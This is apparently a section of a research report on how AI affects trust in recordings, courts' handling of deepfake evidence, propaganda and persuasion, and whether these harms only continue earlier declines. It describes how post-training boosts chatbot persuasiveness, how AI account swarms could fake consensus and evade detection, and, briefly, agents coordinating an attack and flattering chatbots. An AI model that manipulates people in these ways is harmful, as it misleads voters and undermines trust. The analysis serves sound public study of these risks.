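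Results for video vary with the material. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants recognised 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but the deepfakes included well-known older ones. Participants were as confident about the fakes as about the real videos. At these rates, when a viewer judges a video to be real, the odds that it is real rise by a factor of slightly less than three, which is weak evidence. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites research on political deepfakes in which people did only slightly better than chance, even with warnings or a reward for being right.

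With audio, people often make the opposite mistake and reject genuine recordings. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) analysed the answers of 1,768 people who judged whether recordings were real. Typical accuracy was about 67%, or 72% among people who rated their computer skills as expert, and listeners did worse on real speech than on most kinds of fake. They were playing an online game about spotting fakes, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be on the phone. Still, the result shows that suspicion alone doesn't make people more accurate.

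### How well software spots fakes

*Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) reports that specialised detectors do considerably better than people in published comparisons, while language models with suitable instructions only match people. But a detector learns from existing fakes, and the next generator may leave different traces. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors' scores on a standard measure of accuracy were 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as forensic analysts. Hany Farid, one of the best-known forensic analysts, says in Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that deepfakes now evade tools he built.

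Even a good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose that 1% of the clips a newsroom receives are fake, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of real clips and 95% of fakes. Of 10,000 clips, it flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 real ones, so only 16% of the flagged clips are fake. An editor can use the detector to decide which clips to examine first, but a politician could cite a false alarm as proof that a real recording is fake. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* cites a study in which people judged more accurately with a detector's help, but a wrong result from the detector could push them towards the wrong answer.

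### The liar's dividend

The best evidence on whether false denials work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023), which reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real scandals involving four politicians, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the report as misinformation or a deepfake.

When participants read about the scandal, the denial raised support for the politician, including among people from the opposing party, and worked better than an apology or silence. When they saw the scandal on video, the denial was largely ineffective. In a further experiment, a fact-check could cancel the politician's gain in support. The denials did not lower general trust in the media.

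The result for video is reassuring, but it may not last. Everyone knows people can make up text. If voters come to see video the same way, denials that work against written reports may start to work against recordings. The study appeared in 2023, before most people had seen convincing AI video, so researchers would need to repeat it to find out. Video may also persuade people because they react more strongly to what they see and hear than to what they read. If so, video would still offer some protection against denials after fakes became common, but fakes would also still be able to mislead people.

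### Disputed recordings in 2026

In February 2026, New York's highest court ruled four to three that a lower court should not have admitted three videos in a child protection case against a mother. The videos were the county's only evidence and seemed to show her partner sexually abusing her 14-year-old daughter. An FBI agent had found them on the computer of a man who said he had hacked the family's security camera. Police matched the room and several objects to the videos, and the mother identified her partner and daughter in screenshots.

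In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, Chief Judge Wilson (2026) considered this insufficient. A 1999 precedent required testimony from someone who had seen the events, looked after the camera or could otherwise establish that the footage was accurate. Nobody had asked the FBI agent whether he had checked for tampering or knew how to. Wilson added that deepfakes make matching details less convincing, because forgers usually start with real pictures of real places. The court did not decide whether the videos were fake.

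The dissenting judges pointed out that nobody had mentioned deepfakes at the original hearing. Judge Singas argued that no software available when police recovered the videos in 2022 could have fabricated them, which the majority disputed. Judge Troutman feared that anyone could now object to a video by suggesting, without evidence, that it might be a deepfake, leaving the other side to disprove it. The ruling would then have created a liar's dividend, but it rests mainly on the older precedent, so New York courts might have rejected the same videos without any mention of AI.

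Iowa's supreme court was less demanding in October. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, but police never found the device that recorded it. The defendant's lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that this video was one. The court upheld the conviction and held that speculation was not enough to exclude the video (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*).

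Unlike the girl in New York, the woman in Iowa testified. But she had been asleep, so she too could confirm the details but not the events. Under Iowa's approach, a defendant gains nothing by merely saying that deepfakes exist. The approach would also admit a skilful fake by somebody who knew what the bedroom and the tattoo looked like, and the jury would have to detect it.

Satellite pictures have been harder to fake than most images, because few organisations can take them and analysts can compare pictures from several suppliers. Journalists and human rights groups use them to check governments' claims about wars. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google paused a feature that added AI to satellite images, after journalists and human rights groups objected. The article shows an AI-generated picture of fires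 on and around Kharg Island, an Iranian island in the Persian Gulf. Anyone with a picture taken by another satellite on the same day could refute such a fake, but it could spread for hours before they did.

### Signatures and watermarks

Camera makers and software companies have developed a way to record where a file came from. The camera computes a short code from the picture and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the picture hasn't changed. The main standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Editing programs that support it add their own signed record of each change.

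A valid signature shows which device or program signed a file, but not that the scene was real. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Many websites also strip the signed data from uploaded files, and most existing recordings never had any. A missing signature is therefore little reason to call a recording fake. Some witnesses, such as protesters whose cameras could identify them to the police, have good reasons to leave it out.

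A watermark can identify AI-generated content. Google's SynthID, for example, changes the pixels of an AI-generated image in a pattern that people can't see but software can detect. This helps with images from companies that cooperate, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, and heavy editing can damage it. A forger could also add some kinds of watermark to a genuine photograph to discredit it.

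### What courts can require

US federal courts set a low bar for admitting a recording. The side that offers it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. A committee of judges and lawyers has drafted an exception for deepfakes, described in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Anyone who calls a recording a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that AI had fabricated it. The side offering the recording would then have to show that it was more likely genuine than not.

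The first requirement is meant to counter the liar's dividend, since a bare accusation would achieve nothing. Judges can also stop lawyers from telling a jury that nobody can believe any video these days. But the requirement could be hard on an innocent person facing a very good fake. Somebody whose ex-partner has cloned their voice may have only their own word that they never made the recorded call, and may not be able to afford an expert. Troutman cites a 2020 article that estimated there were only a handful of qualified experts.

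In May 2026, the committee decided not to change the rules for now. Few courts had faced the problem, and only 15 judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues. This is some evidence that fakes are still rare in federal courts. If so, recordings there keep most of their weight as evidence. However, judges can report only fakes that someone noticed or alleged. A majority in the same survey wanted a rule anyway, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*.

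### Trusting the source instead of the clip

Courts and newsrooms can also ask who made a recording, how it reached them and whether anything else confirms it. In the example of the mayor, suppose the voter also learns of a bank payment that is ten times as likely if the mayor is guilty as if the mayor is innocent. If the payment is independent of the clip, the probability of guilt rises from 31% to 82%, even when fakes are common.

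A Californian court used this approach in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute that it dismissed in September 2025. The judge noticed that a witness on video had oddly little expression. She ordered the plaintiffs to hand over the files' metadata (the stored details of when and how a device made them) and told the people involved to appear in person. The metadata didn't match the pictures, and the judge found that at least two exhibits were AI-made. According to Mondaq's *Altered States Of Evidence*, the court lacked the time, money and expertise to test the others. The fake video was crude, so we can't learn much from the case about how a court would handle a convincing one.

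Documents and text messages need the same checks, although they attract less attention. A Florida woman spent two days in jail after her former partner allegedly used AI to fabricate messages from her, and prosecutors later dropped the charges, according to EIN Presswire's *National Center for State Courts raises alarm over AI-generated evidence*. Erica Yew, a California judge, worries about forged documents such as car titles, which courts usually accept at face value. Phone companies' records could expose some false messages, but someone has to request them before an arrest to prevent a wrongful one.

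Judging a recording by its source puts people at a disadvantage when nobody has a reason to trust them. In May 2020, Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident, but a 17-year-old passer-by's video showed an officer kneeling on his neck. If someone claimed today that her video was fake, it would probably still be believed, because she later testified and other cameras had recorded the same scene. A witness in a dictatorship who must stay anonymous and has the only recording would find it much harder to be believed.

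### Photographs were never proof

Photographers were deceiving people long before AI. In 1869, a New York court heard fraud charges against William Mumler, who sold portraits that appeared to show the ghosts of his customers' dead relatives. The judge released him because the prosecution had not proved how he made them. Prosecutors still struggle to prove fakery. New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution ended in an acquittal, and *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) links that outcome to the difficulty of proving that AI made something. People can also mislead without fabricating anything. HaystackID's *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes* describes a case in which the defendants claimed that a relative had deleted crucial parts of a video, which a deepfake detector could not have confirmed or ruled out.

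National Law Review argues that courts can manage with the rules they have. When a Florida court first considered DNA evidence in 1988, it built on a standard from 1923. Courts have also dealt with forged letters and signatures for centuries by questioning witnesses and comparing documents. Letters remained useful even though anyone could forge one, and recordings could remain useful in the same way.

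This is a good answer to the claim that courts will no longer be able to establish facts, but it is less convincing about the cost of checking evidence. Retouching a photograph took skill, so good fakes were rare enough for an expert to examine each one. If AI makes fakes plentiful, a small court or a child protection agency may have to pay for checks it never needed before. Outside court, many people have no way to check. A voter who receives a clip the night before an election can't order someone to hand over the original file, as a judge can, and may have to judge the clip by who sent it.

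## What AI does to propaganda

Propaganda is organised communication that aims to change what people believe or do for the benefit of whoever is behind it. It may use false claims or selected true ones. Like a fake clip, it has little effect if hardly anyone sees it or if it doesn't change the minds of those who do.

A propagandist has to produce material, choose an audience, reach it and persuade it. AI has made production much cheaper, and in experiments it also persuades people better than skilled humans do. It has improved targeting less. Its effect on distribution is the hardest to judge, because chatbots and AI search summaries sometimes repeat propaganda to users.

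### Cheap production and scarce attention

In *Generative Propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked news site before and after it began using a language model. Afterwards the site published more articles on a wider range of topics, and people in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the site could attract readers, because the researchers gave participants the articles to read.

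Suppose a reader looks at 100 posts a day, picked at random from 10,000, and a propagandist wrote 10 of them. The reader sees one about every ten days. If the propagandist uses AI to write 100, the reader sees about one a day. But if everyone else also uses AI to write ten times as much, the reader is back to one every ten days, because they still only have time for 100 posts. Real platforms favour what people already click on rather than picking at random, so most posts from an unknown account reach hardly anyone.

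The best-known sceptical argument, made by Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) in *Misinformation reloaded?*, starts from this shortage of attention. They argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown because false stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce, and their spread depends mostly on how many people want them. Those people are a fairly small minority who could find such stories long before AI. Better quality may not help the stories spread much either. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* gives one reason: polish can make a story look less authentic.

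Past operations fit this argument. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In 2026, three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles, according to an analysis by the company Graphika reported in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*.

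An operation without an audience can reach one by placing stories in established outlets. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 stories for small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who says the stories seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. Russia had already placed articles under an invented name in 2016. With AI, it takes less work to write as seven plausible reporters, but editors still have to accept the stories.

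### Messages written for one person

Many people fear that AI will write a different message for every voter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much more persuasive this would make the messages. In three experiments, later published in *Science*, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

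Under average conditions, the conversation shifted agreement by 9.4 points. Personalising it, for instance by telling the model about the participant's views, age and party, added only 0.43 points. The sceptics had expected this small effect, and pointed out that targeting relies on personal data and advertising systems, which generative AI does little to improve.

KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects future campaigns to aim AI-made ads at individuals based on their online behaviour. The experiments suggest, however, that a campaign would gain little by rewording a message for each person. They didn't test whether AI can identify the voters who are easiest to persuade, which might be more useful to a campaign.

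### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Instructions and extra training made more difference than personalisation. Telling the models to use facts and evidence produced an average shift of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

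Post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learnt from a huge amount of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the most successful method, the researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. By comparison, the researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power to train a model adds about 1.6 points. A group with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any large company's permission.

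The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Across the experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. If so, developers could make models more accurate, and honest campaigns could check their chatbots' facts, without losing persuasiveness.

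### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, compared AI with people who had trained or worked as persuaders. Participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

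| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations in a typical career | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
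| AI limited to human speed and length | Instruction to provide information | About 9.7 |
| AI | Instruction to provide information | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing errors, and whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

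These conditions favored the AI, because the human persuaders had to type to strangers and couldn't paste in prepared text. A friend, or someone arguing face to face, might be more persuasive.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. However, giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than signing up for a monthly donation.

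AI conversations are also much cheaper. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages, whereas an AI conversation of that length costs pence. A campaign could therefore hold far more conversations for the same money, even if the AI were only as persuasive as the canvassers.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 study's researchers contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable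 effect on what they gave.

A campaign would therefore need to reach people shortly before they vote or talk to them more than once. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or each fade as the first did.

The experiments also paid people for their attention. Participants earned about £12 an hour in the 2026 study, and the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody argued the other side, and the chatbot didn't have to compete with other things to read on a phone, as it would at home. People may also be harder to persuade about candidates they know well than about a single policy. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, found shifts of about 4 points or less among Americans discussing the 2024 presidential candidates, but around 10 points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland.

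A short text can also be a better use of a campaign's effort than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking to an AI was only about one and a half times as persuasive as reading a 200-word message it had written. If a campaign can get twice as many people to read the message as to have the conversation, the message has the larger total effect.

### When chatbots repeat propaganda

On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users who asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence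 Campaigns New Credibility*.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the analysis, attributes the failure to a "data void", a period in which a false claim is online but no reliable source has yet rebutted it. This fits the finding by Ahmed's team at the Brennan Center that chatbots consistently pushed back against familiar conspiracy theories about elections, which reliable sources have rebutted many times. A propagandist therefore has the best chance with a new claim released just before a vote. Brandt thinks a chatbot lends such a claim authority by presenting it as an answer, but she says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots at all.

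Some propaganda operations probably target language models. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of web domains that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network is meant mainly for the software that collects text for training language models. If a model is trained on enough of these articles, it may repeat their claims.

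There is less evidence that propaganda succeeds in manipulating chatbots. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about claims from Kremlin-linked disinformation. Only 5% of the answers repeated the disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning. The researchers attributed this to data voids, topics with little reliable coverage, rather than to successful manipulation of the models. If they are right, more reporting on neglected topics would help, as would chatbot warnings when sources are limited.

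American campaigns also want to influence chatbots' answers to voters. The left-wing group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and suggests ways to change them, and a conservative organisation studies which sources the models cite, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

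So far, few people go to a chatbot for political information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults do so for the midterms. About half of adults never use a chatbot for anything, and most of those don't expect to start within a year (Pew Research Center, *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?*, 2026). *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that people who do bring up politics mostly want facts, such as the date of an election. It cites an audit in which most answers to practical questions about voting were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with worse results in Spanish.

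AI search summaries reach more people. Xinhua reports that about two in five voters in a survey by a foundation of American political consultants had received election details from one. This is compatible with the 8% figure because summaries appear above ordinary search results whether or not the user wanted AI. Most people read a summary and move on, so the form of AI that reaches the most voters is different from the long conversations that persuaded people in the experiments.

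### Swarms of AI accounts

Schroeder and colleagues warn in *Science* about AI swarms, in which many AI agents run social media accounts with lasting identities and memories. The agents work towards a shared aim with little human supervision, but vary what they say and adjust it to people's reactions. Older networks of fake accounts were often easy to detect because they posted identical text at the same time. A swarm could avoid this pattern, test many versions of a message and spend months becoming part of an online community before promoting anything.

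The main danger the paper describes is a fake consensus. People reasonably give more weight to a claim when several others report it independently. Suppose a reader puts the odds of a rumour at 1 to 99, and each independent report doubles them. Seven reports raise the odds to 128 to 99, so the rumour seems more likely true than false. If one operator wrote all seven, they should count as one report and raise the odds only to 2 to 99. A swarm can therefore mislead people without making any one post especially persuasive.

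The warning is partly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional and give no example of a full swarm changing a community's opinion. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can coordinate for days, but breaking into servers is very different from winning people's trust. A swarm would also have to compete for attention, although agents that join existing conversations might get more of it than accounts that post without an audience.

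Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. This would catch both true and false propaganda, but it could also flag real protesters who all start posting at once. Platforms have mixed incentives to remove fake accounts. The accounts inflate the activity figures that platforms show advertisers, but real users may leave if they think they are talking to machines.

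### The 2026 midterm elections

The US midterms on 3 November tested some of these fears. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to at least $187 million. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, won even though one ad showed him laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11", and Talarico won even though another showed him defacing a Bible.

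Strategists from both parties told KPBS that the ads had not been memorable or decisive. But we can't tell from the results how many votes the ads changed, since the Republicans who lost might have lost by more without them. Many of the ads were also deliberately absurd, so the election is weak evidence of what realistic ones would do. Steinhauser expects that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell the difference.

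CNA reports that foreign operations also appeared to have little effect, though experts it quoted warned that some activity may not have come to light. Government defences are unlikely to explain the limited effect. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between federal agencies, the states and industry before the vote. AI companies had also set up election teams, but Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that it was too early to say whether the safeguards had worked. He worries less about changed votes than about a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results don't show.

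Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, found that the large effects people had predicted AI would have on the 2024 elections did not appear, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

### Whether conversation escapes the limits

The sceptics have been right about the quantity of propaganda and, so far, about personalisation. Their 2023 argument is weaker on persuasion, because AI that can answer objections is clearly more persuasive than the same AI writing a single message. That advantage still depends on people taking part in the conversation.

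Suppose a campaign uses AI to text a million voters, and 5% of them reply and talk for long enough to feel the full effect measured in the laboratory. Agreement among all the voters contacted would rise by about 0.65 points on average, and only about 0.1 points would remain ten months later. An opposing campaign with the same tools might cancel that shift, but a small shift could matter in a very close race if only one side had them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations.

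The sceptics' point about attention hardly applies to the danger LeCun sees in a few companies running everyone's assistants, because users have already chosen to talk to those assistants. Such a company could slant the answers to everyday questions without starting a political conversation or planting articles for a model to find.

A field experiment could measure how much voters' inattention limits these campaigns. Researchers would randomly choose which voters receive an AI's messages, then compare everyone contacted, including those who never replied, with voters who received an ordinary text or nothing. They would need to measure opinions and turnout on election day and again some months later. If the AI's messages made almost no difference across everyone contacted, the laboratory results would matter little for this kind of campaigning.

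## Whether these harms only continue an existing decline

When ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, reading scores in rich countries had been falling for about ten years, and Americans had been losing trust in the news since the 1970s. According to the continuation view, AI therefore can't have started these declines and can at most add to them.

The view is strongest as an argument about remedies. Whatever caused the decline before 2022 is probably still causing it, so most of the harm would remain if AI were removed. A school that banned chatbots might still see its reading scores fall because pupils spend their evenings on their phones. A country that banned deepfakes would still have voters who want to believe false stories and local newspapers that can't afford reporters.

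### What was falling before chatbots

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, regularly tests 15-year-olds through its PISA programme. NDTV's *Are Teenagers Becoming Weaker Readers In Digital Age?* reports that the average reading score in OECD countries peaked around 2012 and fell from 489 points in 2015 to 461 in 2025. The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* reports that the OECD equates the loss since 2015 with about a year and a half of learning. Mathematics scores fell by 22 points over the same decade, or slightly more than a year of learning.

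The OECD doesn't blame the decline on a single cause. It notes that the decline began before the pandemic in many countries and coincided with more screen time and less reading for pleasure. Pupils have particular trouble with long texts and with evaluating what they read.

American results are similar. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the average reading score of eighth-graders, aged 13 or 14, fell from 268 in 2013 to 263 in 2019, 260 in 2022 and 258 in 2024. In the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, the average literacy score of Americans aged 16 to 65 also fell, from 271 in 2017 to 258 in 2023, and the share at the lowest levels rose from 19% to 28%. The later interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long, so AI can hardly explain that fall.

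Trust in the news has the longest record. In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* gives 53% for 1997 and 28% for 2025. Trust has fallen in both parties, to record lows of 8% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats in 2025, according to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025). There is no comparable data series for trust in recordings, so the argument that deepfakes only continue an existing decline relies on the long history of faked photographs.

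### Where there was no decline

Average science scores in OECD countries fell between 2009 and 2022 but barely changed between 2022 and 2025, according to NDTV's *PISA 2025*. *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that British pupils read as well in 2025 as in 2022. Outside the OECD, reading scores fell by only 16 points over the decade and mathematics scores by 8. *Сривът на PISA 2025 по света е повсеместен и исторически* ("The PISA 2025 collapse is worldwide and historic"), in the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА, lists eleven school systems whose science scores rose between 2015 and 2025, including Lithuania, Turkey, Thailand and Uruguay. Turkey and four others increased their share of top performers and reduced their share of weak ones.

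Trust in news has also held up better elsewhere than in the United States. In the annual survey of dozens of countries by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, the share of people who said they trust most news most of the time was 44% in 2021, during the pandemic, and 40% each year from 2023 to 2025. In Finland it was 67% in 2025.

These exceptions count against any claim that chatbots inevitably lower scores or trust, because Britons and Finns have the same chatbots as everyone else. They also weaken the view that the decline would have continued anyway. If some countries avoided or reversed it, others may be able to as well, so it matters more whether AI makes this harder.

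### Two forms of the view

Some people conclude from this history that AI isn't the cause and so deserves no special alarm, while others conclude that the decline was already grave and AI is speeding it up.

The general claim that these harms only continue an existing decline is mostly made informally. The published versions concern misinformation and democracy, while in debates about schools the claim tends to appear as a passing remark that scores were already falling. Nobody appears to have published a full defence that covers learning, evidence and propaganda together.

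The clearest statement of the calm form of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined every case in a database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Another collection of misinformation, about the US election, contained seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, as AI-made content.

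Kapoor and Narayanan conclude, as Simon, Altay and Mercier do, that political misinformation depends mainly on demand, since a crude fake is good enough for partisans who already agree with its message. They blame political polarisation and two decades of falling newspaper revenue for the state of public information. They make an exception for the liar's dividend, which they call a real danger.

In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, the security expert Bruce Schneier agrees with their analysis and adds that people share such material partly to signal which side they are on. Integrity Institute's *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* argues that AI tools "primarily facilitate old harms on existing platforms". The main false stories of the 2024 US campaign fit this account. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that AI did not drive the spread of false claims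 about immigrants eating pets or about hurricane relief. But it also quotes a researcher who thinks deepfakes stirred up hostility between the parties, an effect that a search for changed votes would miss.

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could irreversibly corrode liberal democracy without malfunctioning or falling into the wrong hands, because it "only needs to amplify existing trends", especially the concentration of capital. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* similarly predicts that AI will worsen the worldwide retreat of democracy through surveillance, distraction and the replacement of workers. Some people who want AI development to stop also accept that the problem is old. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with people who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, says that misinformation is already widespread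 but that powerful AI may make it worse.

### AI as normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan extended their argument far beyond elections in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. A new method first has to become a useful product, then individuals learn to use it, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides on the paper illustrate the first steps with language models, a code editor built on them, and people who use the editor to make simple apps. Faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed up the later stages.

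The essay lists harms such as inequality, the erosion of social trust, pollution of the information ecosystem and the decline of the free press, and describes AI's role in them as "an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society". Kapoor and Narayanan write that if AI is a normal technology, these harms become far more important than the catastrophic ones, though people often read the essay as a reason for calm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reject the reading "nothing to see here, move along". They point out that the popularity of AI companions and some of the harm done by overly flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened.

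Kapoor and Narayanan's case for slow change is weaker for pupils and propagandists than for companies. A hospital has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and rearrange its work before AI changes much, while a pupil can get help with homework by opening an app. By 2025, according to The Indian Express, 46% of pupils in OECD countries said they used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. That figure doesn't show how much of their work they handed over, and Kapoor and Narayanan rightly warn against confusing access with heavy use. But pupils don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, and in a May 2026 essay Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't either.

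Other critics object to the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of what came before. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that even the Industrial Revolution is a close enough parallel, because AI could also take over the mental work that displaced workers moved into at that time. A gradual start is compatible with almost any later course, so it is poor evidence that AI will follow past patterns, but neither objection shows that AI will break with them.

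### A test for a change of pace

The calm and the grave form make different predictions about a long series such as reading scores. The simplest way to compare them is to fit a line that can bend when AI arrives:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here y is the score at time t, a is the starting level, b is the yearly change before AI, and t₀ is the date AI arrived. The last term is zero until t₀ and then adds c points each year. If the earlier trend simply continues, c is zero. If c has the same sign as b, the trend has accelerated, and if it has the opposite sign, the trend has slowed or reversed.

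Take reading in OECD countries, with 2022 as t₀, because pupils took that year's PISA test before ChatGPT came out. The average fell from 489 in 2015 to 476 in 2022, so b is about −1.9 points a year. Had this continued, the 2025 average would have been about 470. It was 461, which is 9 points lower after three years, so c is about −3.1. The same calculation for other series, using only their end points and the 2022 figure, gives mixed results:

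| Series | Yearly change up to 2022 | Yearly change since 2022 | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, OECD average, 2015–2025 | −1.9 | −5.0 | −3.1 |
| Mathematics, OECD average, 2015–2025 | −1.9 | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| Reading, US eighth-graders, 2013–2024 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| US trust in the media (percentage points), 1972–2025 | −0.7 | −2.0 | −1.3 |

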